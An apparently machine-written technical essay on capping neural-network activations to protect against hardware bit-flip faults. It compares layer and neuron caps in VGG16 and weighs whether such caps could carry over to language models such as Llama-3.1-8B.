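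Neither team measured energy. Chen and colleagues counted arithmetic operations as a proxy and found an increase of 0.53%, less than a quarter of the increase in running time. At constant power, energy would rise by the same percentages as running time. These delays seem acceptable even in a self-driving car, which must process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds, according to an estimate Chen and colleagues cite. A detector that takes 25.5 milliseconds could run up to 29% longer with a safeguard and still meet that limit.

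### Mixing layer and neuron caps

VGG16's first two layers contain almost half of its neurons because they work at the image's full resolution. Replacing neuron caps with layer caps in those two layers would nearly halve the memory that caps need, and the compromise in the table reduces that memory by 98%. Whether the network stays as well protected depends on where faults do the most damage.

*Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks* (Ahmadilivani, 2025) presents ProAct, a hybrid that combines layer caps with neuron caps and trains the thresholds progressively. It aims to improve resilience and use less memory. The software published with it, *Reliable ReLU Toolbox (RReLU) To Enhance Resilience of DNNs*, also implements other capping methods, so an engineer could compare granularities on one network before choosing. Its example covers the same fault rates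 as FitAct's tests, from 0.1 to 30 flips per million bits.

### When someone chooses the bits

The tests of Ranger and FitAct used random faults. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip might change the answer while keeping every activation below its cap. Neuron caps would make this harder than layer caps would, but they couldn't prevent it.

*Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges* limits the weights instead, training each layer to use the narrowest range of weights that preserves performance. If an eight-bit weight can lie between −1 and 1, flipping its most significant bit changes it by 1. Narrowing the range to between −0.25 and 0.25 reduces that change to 0.25. This limits the damage from each random or deliberate flip before any activation is computed.

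### What carries over to language models

Limits per neuron would also take more memory than limits per layer in a language model, but very little. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each would need two limits because activations can be strongly negative as well as positive. At two bytes per limit, they would take up 1.8 megabytes, or about 0.01% of the memory for the weights. This share is much smaller than in VGG16 because an MLP neuron can use the same limits for every token, while FitAct stores a separate cap for every position in an image.

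Limits per neuron would be harder to set than limits per layer. A layer's maximum comes from thousands of neurons, and Chen and colleagues found that it settled quickly as they added training images. A single neuron's observed maximum depends on how often that neuron is active. If it responds mainly to a rare subject, a general sample of text might never bring it near its true maximum, and the cap would then silence it on questions about that subject. A hybrid could avoid some of these mistakes by using layer limits wherever there is too little data on single neurons.

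FitAct's success is only weak evidence for steering a language model neuron by neuron. A cap can ignore what an activation means, because a value of 16,000 from a neuron that otherwise never exceeds 2 is almost certainly wrong whatever the image contains. In a language model, a request for nerve agents and a history question about their ban both produce activations in the normal range, so a cap couldn't tell them apart. Fault protection is also easier to test, because engineers can create as many faults as they need by flipping bits and use the undamaged network's output as the right answer. For a language model, someone has to judge which chemistry questions it should refuse.

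The two safeguards could also interfere with each other. AUSteer can multiply a single dimension by 46, which might trigger a cap placed after the edit. A service that used both would therefore have to apply the caps first.
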